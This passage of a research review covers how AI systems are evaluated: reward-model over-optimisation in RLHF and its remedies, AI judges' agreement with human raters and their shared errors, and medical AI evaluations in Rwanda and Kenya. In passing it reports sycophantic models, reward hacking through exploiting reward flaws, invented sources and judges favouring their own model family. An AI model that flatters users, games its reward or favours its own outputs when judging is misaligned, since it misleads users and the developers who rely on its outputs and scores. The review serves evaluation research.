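The accuracy figures and the ratings also come from different conversations. Participants discussed matters of opinion or polished an email, so they had little chance to catch the model conceding a factual point. The objective version may have been rated lower for its tone rather than its accuracy, and a politer version might have been just as accurate and rated higher. An AI grader found the finished emails about equally good in all groups. The study therefore shows that satisfaction can differ a lot even when the work is about equally good, but not that users would knowingly give up accuracy for agreement.

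### Fresh ratings, ensembles and limits on optimisation

Developers have known about over-optimisation for years and have ways to contain it. One is to collect fresh ratings as the model changes. If a model has begun to invent sources, raters will see them in the next batch of outputs, and developers can train a new reward model on those ratings.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If developers reach a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

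*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 7.4, training in one round ends with a gold score of zero, while training in four rounds ends at 5.1. The four-round figure is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each round brings the same gains as the first and that the rounds' distances can be added together.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but under most methods the improvements became smaller after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every method tested. Training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of using the data. Restarting the language model from its original state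 each round was the safest choice, because bad behaviour learned early often persisted.

Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer. If three models score an answer 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7, but a cautious developer can use the 3 because the answer may be exploiting a quirk of the two models that gave it a 9. Wolf and colleagues describe the gains from ensembles in earlier work as limited. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning high scores earned by exploiting flaws in the reward. Ensembles can only catch mistakes that their members don't share. If all three models learned from raters who like flattery, all three may give a 9 to a flattering answer.

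Fresh ratings correct a reward model that has misjudged what raters want, but they don't correct a preference for flattery that the raters share. Fresh votes on Arena have the same weakness. The simulations can't show this problem because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines quality.

Developers can also limit how far training moves the model. A common method is a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward as the model moves further from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping training earlier, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the limit should rise by only 2.3 units of KL divergence when developers have ten times as many comparisons.

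Stopping early avoids the worst of the decline if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. In the experiments, the gold score shows this. A company training a real chatbot has no gold score, so it has to find the peak using a measure of quality that the training hasn't influenced.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. These changes should make it harder to release another model that is sycophantic in the same way. If a model has a fault that no test covers, a tester would still have to notice it, and the company would have to act on one person's doubts when its users seem happy.

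## AI judges: agreement with people and shared errors

Expert evaluators are slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals took over an hour on average for each comparison of pieces of work. Developers therefore leave much of their scoring to AI judges, and usually defend this by showing that a judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Judges often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is less reassuring than it seems.

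### How developers prompt a judge

To compare two answers, the judge receives the user's prompt and the answers, labelled A and B. Under a common template, the judge must be impartial, explain its choice briefly and finish with the letter of the better answer. Kohli (2026) used this template for one of the tests in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and shuffled which answer came first.

To score a single answer, an AI judge receives the answer and a scale. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the judge also receives a correct reference answer. The judge gives 0 if the answer doesn't match the reference, 2 for a partial match and 4 for a full match. The software runs the judge twice, with the two texts in different orders, then divides each score by 4 and averages the results. Scores of 4 and 2, for example, give a final score of 0.75.

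A reference answer makes judging much easier because the judge only needs to compare two texts and doesn't have to determine the correct answer itself.

### Agreement with people since 2023

AI judges became common after MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of how well chatbots follow instructions. According to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), MT-Bench's judges agreed with expert annotators 85% of the time. But they didn't consistently reproduce the experts' ranking of the best models.

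GDPval, a harder test from OpenAI, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations contributed from their own work, such as making spreadsheets and slide decks. Other professionals in the same occupations ranked unlabelled attempts at these tasks, and OpenAI trained a grading model to imitate them. The model agreed with individual experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the model as a cheap proxy but still recommend human grading.

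Other studies report the same pair of figures for different kinds of judgement. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), the judge answers rubric questions about plans for analysing health data. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), it picks the better of two AI-written research reports, and in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) it decides whether a chatbot's response counts as a given violation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) treats two percentage marks as agreeing if they are within ten points of each other. *MKA* (2026) uses pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks.

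| Study | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 66% | 71% |
| *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | 40% | 46.7% |
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The difference between 66% agreement with people in 2025 and 96% in 2026 doesn't establish that AI judges have improved. Agreement between people also varies, from 46.7% to 99.8%, because some of the questions are much easier to settle than others. The gap between judge-human and human-human agreement shows no trend. The statistics aren't always comparable either, since *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports Cohen's kappas instead of percentages, with values of 0.45 to 0.64 between experts and similar values for its judge.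 Measuring improvement would require running old and new judges on the same outputs and comparing them with the same human ratings.

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair of research reports, seven experts in ten prefer the same one. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always picks the report most experts prefer will agree with 70% of them. The judge in *The Alien Space of Science* may have done something like this, though the study used only ten pairs and its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%.

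An AI judge can also agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other and still make many more errors than they do. In *MKA*, people disagreed with each other on 0.2% of verdicts, while the judge disagreed with them on 3.8%, 19 times as often. *MKA* describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement.

AI judges may handle coarse distinctions better than fine ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. The human reviewers' median ratings were 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. The comparison favored the human ratings, because the conference used them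 in its decisions and the study averaged each paper's human ratings but used only one review from each model.

### Position, length and self-preference

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards answer A in his comparison test, even though the prompt included a warning against bias. He doesn't give the size of the effect in his main results, but Norman and colleagues' figure of 69% for Qwen 3 8B shows how large it can be. Shuffling the answers stops the bias from helping one model overall, but individual verdicts are still noisy.

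Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Studies that Dorner and colleagues cite found this bias in AI judges, along with a preference for lists. The bias seems to depend on the judge. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, padding misled Llama-3.1-8B far more than GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers written by its own model or a close relative. It is hard to measure because a model's answers might really be better. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used medical questions that three models had each answered. Two of those models came from families that also supplied judges. The researchers checked whether a judge rated its own family's answer higher, relative to the other two, than people and the remaining judges did. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations, which could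 easily be chance. Earlier studies found self-preference, but this result from two model families suggests that it isn't universal.

### Three correlations

Developers can test for biases they have thought of, but Mukherjee and colleagues looked for shared errors without having to name them first. They compared the correlations among AI judges' scores, between AI judges' and people's scores, and among different people's scores.

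The study covers 42 judges, including retrained versions of the same models, and two benchmarks of questions from India. Its clearest results come from just five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) on one benchmark. That benchmark has questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, and three people rated each of the 1,182 answers.

| Rubric | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human | Judge–human as share of human–human |
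|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues class linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented claims) as subjective. On both, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Most of this gap disappeared on task quality, which is whether an answer meets checkable requirements.

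Noise alone can't explain the gap between judge–human agreement and agreement within each group, so the judges must share something that the people don't. If judges and people were measuring the same thing with independent errors, the judge–human correlation should be about the geometric mean of the judge–judge and human–human correlations. For linguistic acceptability, that is √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36, well above the observed 0.21. The ratio of the observed correlation to the expected one roughly estimates how closely the judges' common view matches the people's once noise is removed. It is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

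This doesn't tell us who is right, because three people can share a bias too. The contrast between subjective and objective rubrics also relies on only one objective rubric. Calling hallucinations subjective is odd, since anyone can check at least some invented claims.

The other benchmark covers medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. On average, AI judges correlated at 0.18 with each other and 0.09 with people. Both correlations are very low, but noise in the human ratings could explain some of the low correlation with people. The dataset pools all its human ratings, so there is no human–human correlation for comparison.

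### Why an average of raters flatters the judge

Many studies compare a judge with the average of several people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's score and so easier to match. On task quality, averaging raises the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519 without any improvement in the judges themselves. The higher figure isn't directly comparable with the human–human correlation of 0.474, which still compares one rater with another.

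The increase follows from a standard formula. If a judge correlates at *r* with individual raters, and the raters correlate at *h* with each other, its correlation with the mean of *k* raters is

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*h*))

With *r* = 0.418, *h* = 0.474 and *k* = 3, this gives 0.519.

To compare AI judges with people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well the judges and one of the three human raters each agreed with the average of the other two raters. On task quality, the correlation was 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the person (reported as angles of 60.7° and 56.4°, whose cosines are the correlations). The best judge did slightly better than the person.

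Percentage agreement also makes a judge look better when it is measured against the majority of experts rather than against individual experts. The judge in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* agreed with individual experts 82.4% of the time and with the majority 86.9%. Experts agreed with each other 82.2% of the time, so a reader who saw only that figure and the 86.9% would conclude that the judge was better than the experts.

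### What further training changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to improve three open models as judges of the medical answers. Before training, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of people's scores. Fine-tuning on human ratings, followed by training on human preferences, raised the spread to slightly more than people's, but the average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

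Training mostly changed how widely the judges spread their scores, or moved the scores in ways unrelated to people's ratings. For example, a judge that had scored three answers 6, 7 and 8 might now score them 4, 7 and 10, which uses more of the scale but keeps the same ranking. By the study's measure, at most 3.5% of the change in scores was toward human judgement. On completeness, training reduced the judges' agreement with people.

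The most successful method, putting examples rated by people into a trained model's prompt, raised one model's correlation to 0.18, above GPT-5.5's 0.12. Developers who want a judge to follow a community's standards should probably show it examples of those standards, but even the best result was weak.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Another common remedy is to ask several judges. Suppose that each judge's error has variance σ² and that any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The error in the average of *n* judges then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, whereas with *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

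*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges (10/5.5). Adding more judges with the same correlation, ρ, cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or 2.

Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The models' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.39), which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges with similar error rates.

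Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Using judges from different companies did not prevent shared errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Dawid–Skene weighting did slightly worse than a simple majority vote, as expected when raters share errors.

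Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people had split, and a judge that sided with 45 of the hundred people counts as wrong. But he found an even higher correlation, 0.44, on RewardBench, where the better answer in each pair is fixed in advance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer when answering questions, and that this is more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

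Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models made less correlated errors (0.21) and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

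The figure for the strong judges may be too high. Suppose that 4% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, and that two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. Both will appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.46, because a judge's correct answer is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. Kohli avoided this version of RewardBench because AI models had supplied some of its labels. Hossain and colleagues found that label errors had a small effect, but they tested this only for the ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes would hide the effect.

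A higher effective number doesn't always mean a more accurate panel. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strong judges alone scored 93.3%. On a separate safety dataset, though, those three were less accurate when they voted (68.0%) than they were individually on average (71%).

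Shared errors also make weak results look significant. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on each pair are not independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples. For one category of prompts, the result was significant in 79% of samples when every vote was counted separately, and in 52% when each pair was counted once.

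When Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of all five of their AI judges on linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the average of two people's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38, compared with 0.43 for one held-out person. The researchers extrapolate that no panel of such judges, however large, would match one person on either subjective rubric.

That estimate may be slightly too pessimistic, because it assumes that the gain from each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, whereas the gains shrink more slowly in the standard formula. With the study's correlations, that formula gives an unlimited panel of AI judges 0.42 on linguistic acceptability, about level with one person, and 0.49 on hallucinations, slightly ahead of one person's 0.44. An unlimited panel of people would reach 0.73 on both. A developer who paid for hundreds of these AI judges would therefore get roughly what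 one extra person would provide. Pooling did not fix the shortcomings of AI judges of clinical answers either, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026).

### Correcting many scores with a few true labels

A few reliable labels can correct a bias that more judges would leave in place. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200 answers, chosen at random, and pass 72% of them, while the judge passes 81% of the same 200. The judge is 9 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 71%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

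estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labelled ones

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but each model needs its own, as Fiedler's work showed.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points, and can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets those 70 and 10 more right, and model Y gets all of those and another 10 right, so their true scores are 80 and 90. Scored against the judge's answers, X gets 90, because it matches the judge on the 70 questions both get right and the 20 both get wrong. Y gets only 80, because it is marked wrong on the 20 questions that it answers correctly and the judge does not.

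Experts' time is the main cost, so a judge's practical value depends on how many expert labels it saves. If the judge's scores correlate at ρ with the true ones, *n* expert labels plus unlimited judge scores are at most as informative as *n*/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. With 100 expert labels, that limit is 133 at ρ = 0.5 and 526 at ρ = 0.9.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, this factor can't exceed 2. Their main proof assumes that every score is either pass or fail, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that the labelled answers are a random sample. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.

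To see why the limit holds, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge marks 60 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, but also marks 80 of the right answers as wrong, so 880 of its verdicts are correct.

1. A judge that passed everything would be correct 900 times. The real judge does no better than that, so at least half of the answers it fails must be right. Here it is 80 out of 140.
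2. An answer is therefore at least as likely to be right as wrong, whichever verdict it gets. A "fail" raises the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 43%, and a "pass" lowers it to about 5%.
3. If the chance that an answer is wrong is *p*, the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*). This is at least *p*/2 as long as *p* is no more than a half. Averaged over both verdicts, the remaining variance is at least half the share of wrong answers, and so at least half of the original variance.
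4. The verdicts thus explain at most half of the variance, which means that ρ² is at most 0.5 and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

In the example, ρ² is about 0.20, so 100 expert labels do the work of only 124, despite the judge's accuracy of 88%.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MT-Bench and the MMLU knowledge test. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little, but not enough to exceed the limit for a stronger model.

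The limit matters most when a company evaluates a new model that may be better than any available judge. It is less strict when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed by up to a factor of eight. Reference answers help here because comparing a text with a correct answer is usually easier than producing one.

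### When a judge can replace people

The case for AI judges is strong for tasks with reference answers. Han and colleagues at Nvidia had 54 models score 1,994 answers to questions about documents, with a reference answer for each. Three trained experts scored the same answers, with an average kappa of 0.801 between them. Half of the models met the study's standard for human-level agreement, and the best reached 0.813. Some fairly small models passed while larger ones failed. A company with reliable reference answers could reasonably use one of the better judges for most of its routine scoring.

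When there are no reference answers, a developer can test a judge against a small group of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. It tests whether the judge represents the group at least as well as one of its human members would, after allowing for the judge's lower cost. A companion measure estimates the probability that the judge's label is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator's, for example because it is closer to the majority.

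Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four styles of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the test. This is encouraging, and the test is a much better basis for a decision than an arbitrary cut-off such as 80% agreement. But passing with the best of up to 24 combinations is easier than passing with one chosen in advance, so a developer who has tried many should confirm the best one on new examples. The test also uses the annotators as its standard, so a judge that shares their biases will pass it.

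Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, study chatbots that offer emotional support and put the correlation between human raters in this area at about 0.45. They argue that people disagree too much to serve as a standard, so AI judges must be validated in other ways. They check that judges from different model families agree, that findings recur with new judges, and that the scores reproduce a known ordering of older and newer models.

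Huang and colleagues are right that one person's rating is a poor standard for emotional support. But averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise. If raters correlate at 0.45 with one another, the mean of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.89. Where people disagree because they want different things from a conversation, developers can measure the range of opinion. Agreement between AI judges is a poor substitute for either the average or the range of human ratings, since judges from different companies share so many errors. In Huang and colleagues' data, the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.40 with people's self-ratings of real support conversations, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. They say that their checks don't replace a trial in which people use the same rubric.

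## Medical answers: doctors' ratings, AI ratings and patients' outcomes

When AI judges and people make the same mistake, comparing their scores won't reveal it, but in medicine the patient's later health sometimes can. True quality here means how much the advice helps the patient. Because outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, evaluations usually rely on doctors' ratings instead.

### AI judges and doctors in Rwanda

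Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges' ratings of medical answers with doctors' ratings. Rwandan community health workers wrote the questions to simulate requests for clinical advice. The study used a random sample of 524 questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Each question had up to six answers, from five language models and a local clinician, for a total of about 3,000.

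Six general practitioners from a district hospital scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, omissions, likelihood of harm and demographic bias. Two doctors scored each answer independently, then a third led them in discussing any scores more than a point apart. The final scores are therefore partly a consensus, and the researchers did not record how much the discussions changed them.

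The five AI judges received the same criteria, four scored examples and an instruction to ignore length. A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main error on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient |
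| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| Best weighted combination | 5 | Mixed |
| Equally weighted combination | 1 | Mixed |

(The paper's discussion gives GPT-5 only one match.) The best combination gave Claude 45% of the weight, Gemini 38% and MedGemma 16%. The researchers chose these weights to fit the doctors' scores and apparently tested them on the same scores, so even five matches may be an overestimate.

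No weighting of the AI judges' scores could have matched the doctors' ratings on demographic bias. The doctors saw some bias in the answers, but the AI judges gave nearly all of them the top mark of five, so any weighted average would also be close to five. The doctors may have been wrong about some answers, but scores this uniform are no help in finding biased ones.

Matching the doctors' average is also easier than agreeing with them about individual answers. A judge that gave every answer the doctors' average score would pass the test without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. On individual answers, Kendall's tau averaged 0.51 between AI judges, 0.37 between doctors and 0.24 between an AI judge and a doctor. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in India.

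The doctors were also biased. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high when a person had written the answer. The corresponding figure for AI judges rating their own model family was at most 1.66. Williams and colleagues point out that an AI judge might disagree with doctors because it is closer to the right answer, but they can't test this because their data include no independent standard of correctness.

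The doctors earned about $9.17 for each response they evaluated, while Claude, the most expensive AI judge, cost about $0.12. In Kinyarwanda, AI judging cost 4% to 11% more than in English, and four of the five judges' scores were further from the doctors' scores, although the change for Gemini was uncertain. The gap grew most for MedGemma, by 0.24 points.

### Criteria that doctors write in advance

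OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) gives the judge a simpler task. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. One might be that the answer says which medicine to take and at what dose. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or unmet. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's team found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it evaluated.

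The form of the question probably explains much of the contrast with the four matches out of 11 in Rwanda. Checking whether an answer states a dose takes much less medical judgement than rating from 1 to 5 how well it suits a rural Rwandan clinic. On HealthBench, the physicians already exercised most of that judgement when they wrote the criteria. But the score covers only what they thought to include, so an answer could meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous sentence that nobody had anticipated.

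A German benchmark gives the judge a reference answer instead. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that medical students use. Five models answered each question, and physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions. Two rated the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote when there was no majority.

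Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.61. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine AI judges, reached 0.69 against the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for a physician measured against colleagues. But four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them higher than judges from other model families did. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. A developer using one of these models to choose between its own product and a competitor's could easily pick the wrong one.

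The AI judges also rarely abstained. Physicians abstained more often on questions they considered hard, while seven of the nine AI judges abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did. This doesn't prove that the judges were overconfident, because a neurologist may abstain on a pediatric question that a language model can answer, especially when given the reference answer. To find out, researchers would need to check the judges' accuracy on the answers where physicians abstained.

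A hospital could use abstentions to decide which answers to send to a doctor. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* proposes this division of labour for a system that answers patients' questions about medical procedures. Its AI judge closely reproduced physicians' ratings, but the paper recommends using it for screening rather than to replace physicians' ratings.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

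The next step is to rate care that real patients received. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

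*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool or what the study was testing. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the researchers.

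GPT-4.1 and o3, both OpenAI models, rated the notes under the same instructions. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than clinicians without it, after the first month.

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

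The physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. Their disagreement can't explain the improvement, because they didn't know which group a note came from. If anything, it makes the improvement look smaller, much as careless votes shrink a model's lead on Arena.

A more serious possibility is that the notes themselves biased the ratings. The physicians never saw the patients, and by the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician asked about allergies but didn't record the answer, the physicians may have counted an error that never happened. Some of the improvement in history-taking could therefore be better record-keeping, which is useful but doesn't mean clinicians examined patients more carefully.

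The AI judges' larger estimates for history and treatment have two possible explanations. The judges agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, so they may have been less noisy and detected more of a real improvement. But clinicians had also revised their notes to satisfy GPT-4o, and the judges, which were related models, may have rewarded the same features. Korom and colleagues raise this second possibility as an example of Goodhart's law. Telling the two apart would require evidence from outside the notes.

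Doctors' ratings can also depend on who gives them. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could score. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If 7.8% were the true rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 0.03%. The panel rated only 2.5% of recommendations as a major concern, and at that rate the chance would be 8%. The two groups may therefore have differed mainly in what they counted as unsafe. Clinicians had at least partly followed 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations, but follow-up found no patients who had suffered as a result.

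### What happened to the patients

In the 2025 study, Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23), and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The groups were also about equally likely to have gone to a pharmacist or another clinic.

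Even complete answers from patients would have been an imperfect measure. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere when physicians judged their medicines inappropriate, compared with 12.3% when the medicines were appropriate. Patients may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted, whether or not they needed it. A patient's decision not to seek care elsewhere partly measures satisfaction, as a thumbs-up for a chatbot does.

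Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more closely in a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know the assignments phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with only 90.

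The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. The outcome depended partly on doctors' opinions, because Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), republished from the US broadcaster NPR, reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted estimate but not the raw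 rates.

The raw and adjusted results can show opposite effects because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. Suppose failure rates are 3% with the tool and 4% without it at a clinic with sicker patients, and 0.75% and 1% at another clinic. If three-quarters of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic, but a quarter of those without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without it. The tool looks harmful overall even though patients do better with it at both clinics. In the trial, one clinic treated 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another treated 90 and 585.

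Physicians nevertheless rated the care more highly. In a review of 2,000 visits, the adjusted odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. These analyses covered fewer patients and could have missed modest improvements, though they still give some reason to suspect that the notes improved more than the care.

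### Why better ratings may not show up in outcomes

Bad outcomes were rare, so even a real benefit would have been hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect. Under their assumptions about clustering and lost patients, the standard formula gives these sample sizes:

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed |
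|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | about 8,000 |
| 2% to 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| 2% to 1.8% | about 240,000 |

Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Many patients also recover despite an error. The 2025 study's figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most patients in the later trial had infections, and many infections clear up without the right treatment. For example, a patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually feel better within a week anyway.

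A drop of about 7 percentage points means 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, avoiding them would prevent three or four failures per 1,000 patients. That is well within the trial's estimated range of 13 fewer failures to one more. The null result is therefore compatible with the physicians' ratings, but it limits how large a short-term health benefit those ratings can imply. If the tool prevented as many errors in the trial as in the earlier study, probably no more than about 18% of them would have caused a treatment failure within two weeks.

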